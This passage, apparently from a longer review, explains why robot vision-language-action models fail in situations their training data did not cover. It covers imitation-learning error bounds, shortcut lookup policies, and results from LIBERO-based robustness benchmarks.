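# How robot foundation models fail in situations their training did not cover

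## What robot foundation models are and when a situation is new to them

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that controls robots across many tasks. Its developers train it on broad data, mostly recordings of people steering robots through chores. It then turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. These models can fold laundry, clear tables and tidy rooms. They do best in conditions like those in the recordings and can fail at something a person would find trivial when the recordings contain nothing like it.

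Suppose a household robot carries a glass of water from the kitchen, through a hallway, to a person in a bedroom, who takes the glass and tells the robot to go back the way it came. The developers trained the robot on hundreds of recordings of this errand, all of which ended on arrival. None shows a robot turning around at the bedside or the hallway from the bedroom end. The robot's training therefore contains no example of the return trip, even though the robot passed every doorway on the route a minute ago. A person who had just walked the route would hardly count the return as a separate task.

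### From camera images to movements

The most common kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Engineers usually build one on top of a vision-language model (VLM), a general model that reads images and text and writes text. Training on the web has already taught the VLM what a mug looks like and what "put it in the sink" means, but not how to move anything. *π0* (2024), which announced Physical Intelligence's first general robot model, explains that a VLM outputs only discrete pieces of text, while dexterous work needs motor commands up to 50 times a second. The company took a fairly small VLM, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and added a part that produces movements.

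Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write what such a model computes roughly like this:

π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ)

π is the policy, the learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. Iₜ is the set of images from one or more cameras at time t, ℓₜ is the instruction, and qₜ is the measured state of the robot's body, such as its joint positions. The vertical bar means "given", so the policy assigns probabilities to possible movements Aₜ given those inputs. Some robots have additional sensors, such as the palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors that provide input to Helix 02, a humanoid model described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

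The output Aₜ is an action chunk, a short sequence of commands that the policy produces at once. Each command sets a target for the joints or for the robot's hand. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 25 commands covers half a second of movement. Chunks are useful because many large VLAs can compute only a few outputs a second, while the motors need commands far more often. According to Kadam and Parsa, chunks also reduce compounding error, the build-up of small mistakes from one decision to the next. The drawback is that the robot acts on a slightly old picture until the next chunk is ready. Ai, Amin and colleagues note in *π0.7* (2026) that robots often execute only the first part of a chunk and then switch to a new one.

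Early VLAs produced actions the way a language model produces words, rounding each movement to one of a fixed set of symbols. Many current ones instead have an action expert, a smaller network that takes the VLM's internal signals as input and outputs the chunk as continuous numbers. Most action experts learn by flow matching. In training, the network receives real chunks mixed with random noise and learns which way to shift the numbers to recover the real chunk. In use, it starts from pure noise and shifts the numbers a few times to produce a chunk.

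The random start lets the network reproduce the different ways people do the same chore. If half the demonstrations pass a chair on the left and half on the right, a network that learned only the average path would steer into the chair. With flow matching, one starting point can lead to the left-hand path and another to the right-hand one.

Nothing in the formula refers to the past. Most VLAs receive only the current images, instruction and body readings. According to Kadam and Parsa, designers leave history out because long histories take a lot of computation to process, and because policies that train on them can come to rely on cues that accompany the right action without causing it. Only a minority of the 22 models that the survey compares in detail keep any history, and most of those are for navigation. π0.7 is an exception among the models that handle objects. It has an encoder that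 compresses past video frames into a fixed number of inputs, however many frames there are. If a robot without such an addition is standing in the bedroom with an empty hand, its policy receives no information about the trip down the hallway.

### How the policy learns

Imitation learning means training a policy π to reproduce the actions in demonstrations, which are recordings of a task done correctly, usually by a person steering the robot. The training program picks a moment from a recording and feeds the network the images Iₜ, the instruction ℓₜ and the joint positions qₜ from that moment. It compares the network's output with the commands Aₜ that the person gave next, and adjusts the parameters to make those commands more probable. It repeats this over the whole data set. Training therefore maximises the average of log π(Aₜ | Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ) over the recorded moments or, with flow matching,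 an approximation to that average. Moments that are not in any recording don't enter the average, so training doesn't directly constrain what the policy does in them.

Developers train these models in stages. They start with a VLM already trained on web data, then pretrain it on robot data that mixes many tasks and often many robot bodies. For π0, Physical Intelligence combined its own recordings from eight robots with Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of more than a million recordings from 22 robot types. Kadam and Parsa put the company's own recordings at about 10,000 hours. Finally, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and better set of demonstrations for a particular robot or task. In several of the works in the survey, researchers adapted a model to a new task with about 50 demonstrations. Physical Intelligence compares these stages to those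 used for language models, with pretraining giving the robot model a general grasp of physical interaction and fine-tuning making it do one job well.

Laboratories have varied this recipe in the last two years. Some let the robot practise and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that turn out better than expected. Others add videos of people doing chores or data from simulated robots. Ai and colleagues also train on failed and clumsy attempts, and label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so that an operator can request fast, high-quality performance at run time. These methods all widen the data, but the model still depends on what the data contain.

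### What counts as new

Training coverage is the range of scenes, objects, instructions, motions and histories in the training data. A situation is in-distribution when it resembles those data. A distribution shift is a difference between the training conditions and the conditions the robot meets.

Training coverage is uneven within a single model because its parts learn from different data. Kadam and Parsa relay an argument from the developers of UniWAM, a robot model that also predicts video, that a VLA gets its language and its knowledge of objects from images and text on the web but learns about physics only from robot actions. A VLA may therefore match the word "colander" to the right object but have no suitable grasp for it in its training data. The number of hours of training data is a poor guide to where such gaps are.

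Outsiders often cannot check whether a situation was new to a model, because most industrial models train mainly on private data. When a company reports that its robot coped with something new, readers usually have to trust the company about what the training data covered. Of the 43 works on handling objects that Kadam and Parsa tabulate, only 16 give a single count of robot recordings. Some papers give only a phrase such as "thousands of hours".

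Zero-shot means without any training on the new place, object or task, and a claim can hold for one of these but not the others. In September 2026 Figure tested its humanoid model Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes and called the trials zero-shot. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes and tested robots on housework in each"), explains that the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the model, but the three chores were not, since Figure had trained it on each of them with data from other places. Ai and colleagues use the term for a new pairing of robot body and task. Their model folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that the training data never showed folding laundry, though the data did show other robots folding.

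A household produces novelty in at least six ways, and a model can cope with one and fail at the next.

A change of appearance is in principle the mildest kind of new situation, because the right movement stays the same. For example, someone hangs red curtains, or the robot works by lamplight when every recording was made in the daytime. If the policy fails, the curtains or the light have influenced its actions. A change of position is harder because the robot must also move differently. If the mug is at the far end of the counter instead of next to the sink, a robot that copies the recorded movement closes its gripper on air.

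New objects and new words can be grouped because the VLM handles both. For example, a drawer might hold a garlic press that appears in no demonstration, or a guest might ask for the "tumbler" when the people who labelled the recordings always wrote "cup". Web training can help because its data may include both the word and the object it refers to.

The VLM helps much less with a new motion. If every jar in the recordings had a lift-off lid, opening a screw-top jar requires a twist that the policy has never produced, however well the VLM can describe how such jars work. The policy has to learn the twist from robot data or video of human hands.

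A situation can also be new because familiar steps come in a new order. Suppose that in every recording of clearing up after breakfast, the robot puts the milk away and then wipes the table. If somebody spills coffee and wants the table wiped first, the robot has practised both steps, but no recording shows it wiping the table with the milk still there. Ai and colleagues write that earlier VLAs had only a limited ability to combine known skills in new ways, something language models do routinely with what they have learned.

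The last kind is a new history. For example, a robot may have to put two spoonfuls of sugar into a cup of tea. Once the first has dissolved, the cup looks just as it did before, so the current image does not show whether to add another. Researchers call such a task non-Markovian, meaning that the right action depends on what happened earlier as well as on the present view. The robot in the bedroom has the same problem when it is told to go back the way it came, and the motion and wording are also unfamiliar to it.

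In practice, one situation can combine several of these kinds of novelty. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) gives the example of house cleaning, where every home has different objects in different places and the robot has to generalise at many levels at once. All six kinds arise from ordinary events, such as people moving house, buying things or changing their minds, and none requires an attacker to doctor an image or an instruction.

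A robot that fails at a task in an unfamiliar kitchen might have failed in a familiar one too. Ai and colleagues say that earlier VLAs often struggled to carry out even the instructions in their own training data without fine-tuning for the task. To show that the unfamiliar kitchen caused the failure, an experimenter needs to measure the success rate for the same task in a familiar kitchen and change as little else as possible between the two.

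### The systems, and a way round the VLA

Four recent models recur in the evidence on these failures, and they differ a good deal in where their coverage comes from.

- π0.5, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2025, learned from recordings in about 100 homes, together with data from other robots and from the web, and was meant for cleaning in homes outside that set.
- π0.7, from the same company in April 2026, has about 5 billion parameters and accepts, besides the instruction, the quality labels described above and generated pictures of what the scene should look like a few moments later.
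- GR00T N1.7 is the latest version in a line of openly available models from the chipmaker NVIDIA; it has 3 billion parameters, and its pretraining included 20,000 hours of video filmed from the viewpoint of people at work.
- Helix 2.5 departs furthest from the usual recipe, since Figure started from random parameters and pretrained it entirely on its own collection of human behaviour, whereas Helix 02 had started from a VLM.

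Figure's chief executive wrote that the question behind Helix 2.5 was whether a humanoid could enter a home it had never seen and immediately start working autonomously, using its whole body (Adcock, 2026).

Another approach drops the VLA. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connects a general VLM, GPT Astra, directly to a small library of ready-made skills on a humanoid robot: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer, and pick from a drawer. The VLM chooses each skill and its target, and each skill reports whether it worked, so the VLM can change its plan. The robot first explores the room and stores images and laser scans, which the VLM uses to build a simulated copy of the room. In one demonstration, in a kitchen new to the system, a person asked for medicine that was out of sight. The system used its stored images to find the right drawer, and the robot opened it and handed over the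 medicine.

Google has taken a related approach with Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, general models from October and November 2026 that control robot arms by writing and running code. Kadam and Parsa mention both but leave out the models' results because Google has not published the method.

Such systems keep a record of the past that the VLM can consult, so the robot in the bedroom would have a map that includes the kitchen. Physical skills still limit what a robot can do. HomeBody can combine its skills in any order, but it can't open a screw-top jar until somebody adds a skill for twisting.

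## Theory: why gaps in the demonstrations lead to wrong actions

Training constrains a policy only at the recorded moments, so the policy can go wrong elsewhere. Theorists have described two ways this happens. In compounding error, the robot's own small mistakes carry it from a familiar situation into unfamiliar ones. In underdetermination, several different rules fit the demonstrations equally well, and training may produce one that gives a wrong action when the scene or the request changes.

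### How small errors build up

Suppose the robot with the glass of water drifts ten centimetres towards the hallway wall. The people who steered it for the recordings kept to the middle, so the training data don't include the view from beside the wall or the turn away from it. The robot's next action is therefore less reliable than the one before and may bring it even closer to the wall.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Their result concerns a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). In the situations that the demonstrator visits, the policy picks a wrong action with an average probability of ε. If J stands for the expected total cost, π for the policy and π* for the demonstrator, then

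J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

To see where this comes from, assume that the error rate is the same at every step and follow the policy up to its first error. Until then it does what the demonstrator would do, so it meets the same situations, and its chance of a first error at any step is at most ε. By the end of step t, the chance that it has erred at least once is at most tε. The training data put no limit on what happens after that, so the worst case counts every later step as bad. Step t then adds at most tε to the expected cost, and the whole task adds at most

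ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2

This sum never exceeds T²ε. The theorem uses T²ε, the larger figure, because ε is an average over the task, and errors that cluster near the start leave more later steps that can go wrong.

For a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 1% per step, T²ε is 100 bad steps, which is no guarantee because the task has only 100 steps. Summing tε over the steps gives 50.5. The policy gets through the first t steps without an error with probability 0.99ᵗ, so if every step from the first error onwards is bad, the exact expected number of bad steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ over the 100 steps, or about 37.2. The sum of tε is higher because it counts an attempt with several errors more than once. If someone corrects the robot immediately after each error, only the errors themselves are bad steps, and the expected number is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

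The quadratic growth occurs in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous prediction. One mistake makes every later prediction wrong until another mistake happens to cancel it. Even with these cancellations, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 wrong items out of 100 at a 1% error rate.

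The same paper introduced a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. They then let it act, record the situations it gets into, and ask an expert for the right action in each. They add these situations and answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and repeat. The data gradually come to include the view from beside the wall, paired with the turn back to the middle.

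With DAgger, the relevant ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof compares a run in which the expert takes over after step t with one in which the expert takes over a step later. The runs differ in a single action by the policy, which is wrong with an average probability of ε and, when wrong, raises the total cost by at most u. Adding up the T differences gives a bound of uTε. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. With u = 1, the worked example again comes to one bad step. But if the robot drops the glass, the rest of the errand is lost even if the expert takes over, so u can be as large as T and the bound is no better than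 Ross and Bagnell's.

DAgger takes a lot of human work on a real robot. Ross and colleagues proved their guarantee for a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT, and in every round a person has to supply the right action for situations that the robot's own actions led to.

### When the length of the task matters

These bounds suggested for years that imitation from recordings alone must suffer disproportionately as tasks get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which the penalty disappears. They analysed the usual training objective, the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the policy's expected shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

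8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest total reward possible in one attempt, and |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses among. T does not appear in the bound. If an attempt counts only as a success or a failure, R is 1, and the bound is the same for a ten-second task as for a ten-minute one.

The proof starts from the chance that the policy and the demonstrator disagree at least once during a whole attempt, rather than at a single step. This chance is the same whichever is in control, because both pass through the same situations until they first disagree. Recordings of the demonstrator alone are therefore enough to estimate how often the policy will stray. In the worked example that chance is 63%. Ross and Bagnell hold ε at 1% however long the task is. But a longer demonstration also contains more training examples, and Foster and colleagues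 proved that the chance of straying anywhere on the route depends on n, not on the route's length.

The result requires the policy to use the same network at every step, as VLAs do, because otherwise |Π| grows with T. The network must also be able to express the demonstrator's behaviour. If the demonstrator's actions vary in the same situation, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method that consults the expert during training, including DAgger, can improve on plain imitation in every case. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

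Robots fit these conditions poorly in two ways. First, people who steer a robot remember what they did a moment ago and most VLAs have no such memory, so the network often cannot represent the demonstrator's behavior. Second, robot movements are continuous. A policy can choose the same chess move as an expert, but it will almost never output exactly the same joint angle, so a strict count would record an error at practically every step.

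*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures error by how far the policy's movements lie from the demonstrator's. It considers stable systems, in which the effect of a nudge dies away by itself, and demonstrators whose actions are smooth and free of randomness. The paper proves that even under these conditions, there are problems on which every smooth, non-random policy that chooses one action at a time from the current state has a much larger error in use than on the demonstrations. The gap grows exponentially with T, the number of steps in the task. The result covers any learning method that uses only demonstrations.

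The idea of the proof can be illustrated with two robot arms that respond a little differently to commands, each with an expert who knows how to steady it. The recordings don't show which arm is in use, and the corrections that steady one arm unsettle the other. A policy that reproduces the demonstrations therefore makes one of the arms unstable, and tiny errors on that arm grow at every step. A policy that did nothing would be safe on both arms but would not reproduce the demonstrations. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, sending no commands led to smaller errors than any of the policies they had trained.

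This result only partly applies to current robot models because their policies are more complicated than the proof assumes. In the same simulation, a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into actions much as flow matching does, strayed less than a simple network. Executing actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that long enough chunks keep a policy on course if the system is stable without feedback. They also analysed the effect of disturbing the robot slightly during some demonstrations so that the recordings include recoveries. Another remedy is to round movements to a fixed set of symbols, as early VLAs did. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows how to keep the rounding error under control.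 However, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error.

Executing actions in chunks helps because the robot acts on older images, taken when it had strayed less, which look more like the training data. The usual explanation is that a robot with chunks of k actions makes only T/k decisions over T steps and so has fewer chances to err. To test this, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunking with a policy that acts on the image from k steps ago but still decides at every step, so it makes as many decisions as an ordinary policy. In the paper's analysis, an ordinary policy's error can grow like 2ᵀ, while both chunking and the delay reduce the growth to (k + 1)^(T/k). For T = 100 and k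 = 10, that reduces the factor from about 10³⁰ to about 26 billion, though neither number is useful as a guarantee.

Results in simulation were consistent with this. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, the ordinary policy succeeded in 69% of attempts, the policy with chunks in 89% and the delayed policy in 94%. On a harder set of tasks, the delay gave only part of the benefit of chunks, and Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to an averaging effect in chunks. They also note that the error grows far more slowly if the robot moves more or less directly to each commanded position. It then grows like T²ε, as in Ross and Bagnell's result, or like T²ε/k with chunks. Many VLAs output target positions, so these quadratic results probably describe them better than the exponential ones.

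### Two policies that fit the same demonstrations

In the proof with the two arms, it was impossible to tell from the recordings which arm was in use. Underdetermination is a similar ambiguity about which rule the policy has learned. It can make the robot's first action wrong even if the policy reproduces every demonstration perfectly (ε = 0).

Suppose a robot learns "put the bowl on the cabinet" from 50 demonstrations. In all of them, the bowl stands at the left edge of the table and the cabinet is on the right. The same robot also learns "put the plate on the stove", with the plate always in the middle. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe two idealised policies that fit such data equally well. The grounded policy works out which object the words refer to, finds it in the image and reaches for it:

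π_ground(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ)))

Here a is the movement, s is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction, r(ℓ) is the thing the instruction refers to, and g locates that thing in the scene. The lookup policy compares the instruction with those in the training data and repeats the movement that went with the closest one:

π_lookup(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ))

where k(ℓ) is the training instruction nearest to ℓ. The scene s has dropped out of the right-hand side. The lookup policy relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but not elsewhere.

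Chen and colleagues express the condition that allows this in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the data they study,

H(task | ℓ) ≈ 0 and, in most cases, H(task | s) ≈ 0

If a dataset contains ten equally common tasks, there are 3.3 bits of uncertainty about which task a recording shows before seeing the instruction or the scene. The instruction removes nearly all of this uncertainty, and the layout of the scene usually does too. This is harmless by itself, since a good instruction should identify the task. It becomes a problem when the demonstrations of each task are also nearly identical, because the instruction then identifies the movement as well.

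The training objective does not penalise the lookup policy in that case. For a recorded movement a and random noise a₀, the mixture in flow matching is

aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta

where t now runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network has to predict the difference a − a₀. With a squared-error penalty, its best possible prediction is the average

v* = E[a − a₀ | aₜ, t, s, ℓ]

If ℓ already determines a almost completely, this average barely changes when s is left out.

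Let a be the one number in the movement that gives the bowl's sideways position, −30 centimetres in every demonstration, and let the noise a₀ be 10. The correct prediction is a − a₀ = −40. The network can get the −30 from either the image or the words, and its penalty is zero either way. Now add an equal number of demonstrations with the same instruction but with the bowl 30 centimetres to the right. At t = 0 the action input is only noise, so a policy that ignores the image can do no better than predict the middle position. Its squared error is then 900 on every demonstration, while a policy that uses the image still has no error. In use, a policy that relied only on the words would reach left on some attempts and right on others, regardless of where the bowl was.

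The original data had too narrow a conditional action support, which is Chen and colleagues' term for the set of expert movements that the data contain under one instruction. Another thousand demonstrations with the bowl at the left edge would not widen it. DAgger does not necessarily widen it either, because if the robot practises at the same table with the bowl in its usual place, the expert has nothing to correct. To widen the support, the developers need scenes in which the same instruction requires a different movement, and the images must show which movement is right.

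The two policies come apart only on some kinds of test. A nuisance change alters the input but leaves the correct action the same, while a counterfactual change makes a different action correct. Applied to the bowl task, the distinction looks like this:

| Change | Kind | What the lookup policy does |
|---|---|---|
| "Set the bowl on top of the cabinet" | Nuisance | Finds the same entry and succeeds |
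| The bowl is a different colour | Nuisance | Repeats the same movement and succeeds |
| The bowl and the plate trade places | Counterfactual | Reaches to the left edge and takes the plate |
| "Put the plate on the cabinet" | Counterfactual | Moves the bowl to the cabinet, or puts the plate on the stove |

A robot could therefore pass any number of tests with new wording and colours without using the scene to decide what to do. The last row also shows that a policy can respond to language and still get the request wrong, since changed words may only select a different stored movement. The robot in the bedroom has the same problem. If every recorded instruction about the hallway meant "carry this to the bedroom", the closest match to "go back the way you came" is an outward trip.

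### From understanding a request to choosing a movement

Web pretraining could make up for gaps in the demonstrations if a robot model's actions drew on what its underlying VLM understands. The VLM was trained on images of bowls and cabinets in millions of arrangements and can usually point to the right one in a picture. *Position* (Chen, Manchester and Chen, 2026) argues that nobody has verified that this understanding leads the robot to reach for the right one, and that the usual tests cannot verify it.

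They divide what a policy needs into two parts. The semantic part, z_sem, is what the VLM extracts from the image and the instruction: which object, where it is, and what should happen to it. The physical part, z_phys, includes weight, friction and the way surfaces meet. In their reading, current VLA research assumes that

π(a | z_sem, z_phys) ≈ π(a | z_sem)

so that a model which grasps the meaning of a request has all it needs to act. Two identical milk cartons, one full and one nearly empty, show what is wrong with this. The picture and the words are the same, but the full carton needs a firmer grip, and more photographs and captions would not supply the missing information.

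The paper mainly criticises the success rate, which most robot studies report. If a robot hands over a garlic press, which appears in none of its recordings, it may have worked out a suitable grasp, or a grasp it learned for scissors may have happened to work because the two objects are similar. If it drops the press, the success rate does not show whether it misidentified the object or gripped the right one badly. Even if the robot did work out the grasp, it is unclear where that skill came from. Researchers usually call an object new if it is missing from the robot data, but the VLM may have seen thousands of pictures of it. Chen, Manchester and Chen add that benchmarks include only tasks that can be done, so the scores will not show whether fine-tuning has destroyed any ability the VLM had to recognise impossible requests.

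Chen, Manchester and Chen discuss RT-2, an early VLA from Google. It found and approached the right objects but could not cope with a pen that rolled or a banana whose weight shifted. Its developers blamed the limited range of motions in the robot data. Chen et al. find this plausible but point out that the same failures would occur if semantic knowledge were not enough to guide movement. The two explanations are closer than Chen et al. suggest, because a model would have to learn how pens roll from robot data.

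Two points weaken Chen, Manchester and Chen's claim that current designs have no means of acquiring physical information. First, VLAs also train on robot recordings, which show what followed from each movement. A network could learn from these that things that look like cast iron need a firm grip, and from the web that an unfamiliar skillet is one of those things. The paper itself lists an interaction between web knowledge and robot data among the possible sources of success. Second, most VLAs take in joint readings as well as images. When a heavy carton makes the arm sag below the position it was told to reach, the joint readings show the difference.

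Broad pretraining may therefore supply both physical skill and understanding, but a high success rate does not show that it has. A better test varies one and holds the other fixed. To test physical skill, the experimenter keeps the request and the type of object the same and changes the weight, the surface or the pose. To test understanding, the experimenter can ask for "the heavier cup" when the cups look alike, check which one the robot chooses, and judge the lift only if the choice was right.

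*RoboSemanticBench (2026)* separates the two more simply. The robot has to pick up the block that carries the right answer, and the benchmark scores the grasp and the choice separately. Most of the VLAs could grasp the blocks but chose among them at close to chance, which is 25% with four blocks and 10% with ten. They had the physical skill but failed to link the meaning of the request to the choice of target. π0.5 did modestly better than the rest, plausibly because its robot pretraining data came with labels for the intermediate steps of a task. This gives the reply a little support.

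### How often real models fall into these traps

Theory can show that both failures are possible but not how common they are. Ross and Bagnell's bound describes the worst case, and for tasks of realistic length it is often too loose to be useful. A two-minute errand with two decisions a second has 240 steps, but at a 1% error rate the bound, T²ε, allows 576 bad steps. A real robot may do far better because people often correct small slips while they record demonstrations, so the data contain some recoveries. The exponential results concern systems that mathematicians designed to be difficult.

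Experiments have given conflicting results on how much compounding error matters in practice. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trained policies on a simulated furniture task of picking up a table leg and screwing it into the top. They reasoned that if long action chunks help mainly by limiting compounding error, reducing that error in other ways should make them unnecessary. They raised the number of demonstrations from 100 to 1,000 and, separately, ran three rounds of a DAgger variant with 40 corrections per round. Compounding error had a clear influence with only 100 demonstrations. With 200 or more, neither method changed the best chunk length much, although the corrections did fix missed insertions and bad screwing. Whether the demonstrator relied on memory made a much larger difference.

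Lazzati and colleagues, by contrast, found several LIBERO tasks in which the demonstrators' reliance on memory hardly affected prediction, yet chunks still raised the success rate a good deal. Zhang and colleagues saw a benefit from chunks even with a demonstrator that used no memory, though Zeng and colleagues suspect that a small data set caused it. All of these researchers studied why chunks help, but none counted how many failures in an ordinary kitchen begin with a small slip.

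The case for underdetermination has a similar limit. The algebra shows that a lookup policy can fit narrow data, but whether training produces anything like one depends on the network, its pretraining and the details of training. Real models also adjust their movements to what they see, so they are not pure lookup policies. Still, Chen, Hou and colleagues found that a fine-tuned π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour from its training in 69% of 381 test runs. They designed those runs to probe for this failure, so the figure does not measure how often it happens in everyday use.

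## Simulated tests that change one feature at a time

In a simulator, researchers can change one feature of a task, for example by moving a bowl ten centimetres or rewording an instruction, and keep every other object, texture and joint angle the same. If the success rate over many rollouts then falls, the change caused the fall. Researchers can rarely control conditions this closely in real kitchens, so much of the evidence about which kinds of novelty make VLAs fail comes from simulated tabletops.

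### The LIBERO benchmark

Most of these tests modify LIBERO, a set of 130 tasks in which a simulated arm handles groceries, bowls, drawers and a stove. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study something else: how well a robot that learns tasks one after another keeps its old skills and reuses them. They recorded 50 human demonstrations of each task. The 90 tasks on which Lazzati and colleagues tested action chunks belong to this set, but VLA developers usually report results on four other groups of ten tasks, known as suites:

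- Spatial: the robot puts a bowl on a plate, and the tasks differ in where the right bowl stands.
- Object: the robot puts a grocery item in a basket, with a different item in each task.
- Goal: the objects and their places stay the same, and only the request differs.
- Long: each task has several steps.

Developers fine-tune a model on the demonstrations of these 40 tasks and then test it on the same tasks. The simulator counts a rollout as a success if the objects end up in the required state, such as the bowl being on the plate.

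LIBERO scores have risen close to the maximum. A table in *Beyond Which* (2026) lists OpenVLA, an openly available VLA from 2024, at 76.5% and models published in 2026 at 96.5% to 98.5%. In November 2026, *NF-VLA* (2026) reported 1,967 successes in 2,000 rollouts, or 98.35%. With so few failures left, the benchmark is barely useful for ranking good models.

These scores reveal little about novelty because the test nearly repeats the training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, describe a task by its instruction l, its visual surroundings W, its objects O, their starting arrangement R₀ and the condition for success G. If a prime marks the test version, LIBERO has

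l′ = l, W′ = W, O′ = O, G′ = G

and R₀′ differs from R₀ only slightly. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, measured how slightly. Over the 50 starting states of a task, the target object's position varies by about 3 centimetres in Spatial and Goal and 5 centimetres in Long. In Object, the task files call for a region 5 centimetres square, but six of the ten tasks put the target at the same point every time.

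Allada and colleagues then gave a simple pick-and-place program the average position of the target, with no camera image and no instruction. It put a can of alphabet soup in the basket in 25 of 30 rollouts. When they varied the can's position across the region in the task file, it succeeded in 10 of 30, and when they gave it the can's true position, it succeeded in all 30. A policy could evidently do well on the original task without locating the can, but they tried this on one task and did not show that trained VLAs rely on the average position in this way.

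### Seven kinds of disturbance

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten published models already fine-tuned on LIBERO, changing one of seven features of the test at a time. They moved the outside camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene by as much as 75 degrees or tilted it by 2 to 10 degrees. They started the arm in a different pose. They also changed the lighting, wall and table textures, image sharpness, the wording of the instruction and the layout of the objects.

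Camera changes lowered the ten models' success rates by an average of 62 percentage points, and new starting poses lowered them by 60. Blurred or foggy images lowered them by 40 points, changes in lighting and layout by about 30 each, reworded instructions by 25, and new textures by 23. The drops varied widely between models. Fei and colleagues assembled the changes into a benchmark of 10,030 test cases, which has also been used to test later models. The scores below are success rates in per cent. OpenVLA-OFT is a variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, and the π0.5 column comes from *CogACT2* (November 2026).

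| What changes | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 13.8 | 56.4 | 78.4 |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 31.9 | 73.6 |
| Wording | 58.8 | 79.5 | 80.8 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 88.7 | 96.2 |
| Textures | 81.4 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 89.0 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 74.2 | 84.5 |
| All cases | 53.6 | 69.6 | 84.4 |

Moving the camera changes the image but not the task, so a pure lookup policy, which ignores the image, would have performed just as well. The models' success rates fell sharply, so their movements do depend on the image. They have apparently learned which arm movement goes with which place in the picture, a relation that holds for only one camera position. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero. With only the outside camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts,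 because a second camera on the wrist moves with the hand and shows the object from close up.

A new starting pose puts the arm somewhere the demonstrations never passed through, as compounding errors do gradually. π0 succeeded in 94% of ordinary rollouts but only 7% of those with a new pose, so it had hardly learned to return to a familiar path. In the layout tests, Fei and colleagues tested the effects of adding objects and moving the target separately. Extra objects made little difference to five of the ten models, including π0, but all ten did much worse when the target had moved.

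Changes also reduce success more in combination than their separate effects would predict. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 86% of rollouts with new textures and 57% with a moved camera. If the two effects were independent, about 51% of rollouts with both changes would have succeeded, but only 38% did. A real home usually differs from the training scenes in several ways at once, so results for single changes probably overstate how well the models would work there.

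In the newest results, models with nearly equal scores on LIBERO can differ widely in robustness. *PAIR* (2026) reports that its own model scores 98.4% on LIBERO and 64.2% on LIBERO-Plus. π0.5 scores slightly lower on LIBERO, at about 97%, but 20 points higher on LIBERO-Plus. It led the fourteen models ranked in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) by 13 points.

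### Instructions that make no difference

Rewording the instructions seems to be one of the milder changes. Fei and colleagues had a language model rewrite them, so that a plate became, for instance, "the flat surface used for holding food". OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points. Either the model could interpret the new wording or the wording had little effect on its actions.

When Fei and colleagues gave the model no instruction, its success rate in the Object suite barely changed. They then named a different item in the same scene and changed the condition for success to match, and the success rate dropped to nearly zero. In the rollouts they describe, the arm carried on with the original task. When told to fetch the butter, for example, it put the alphabet soup in the basket. A model that ignores the instruction will also perform about the same when the instruction is reworded.

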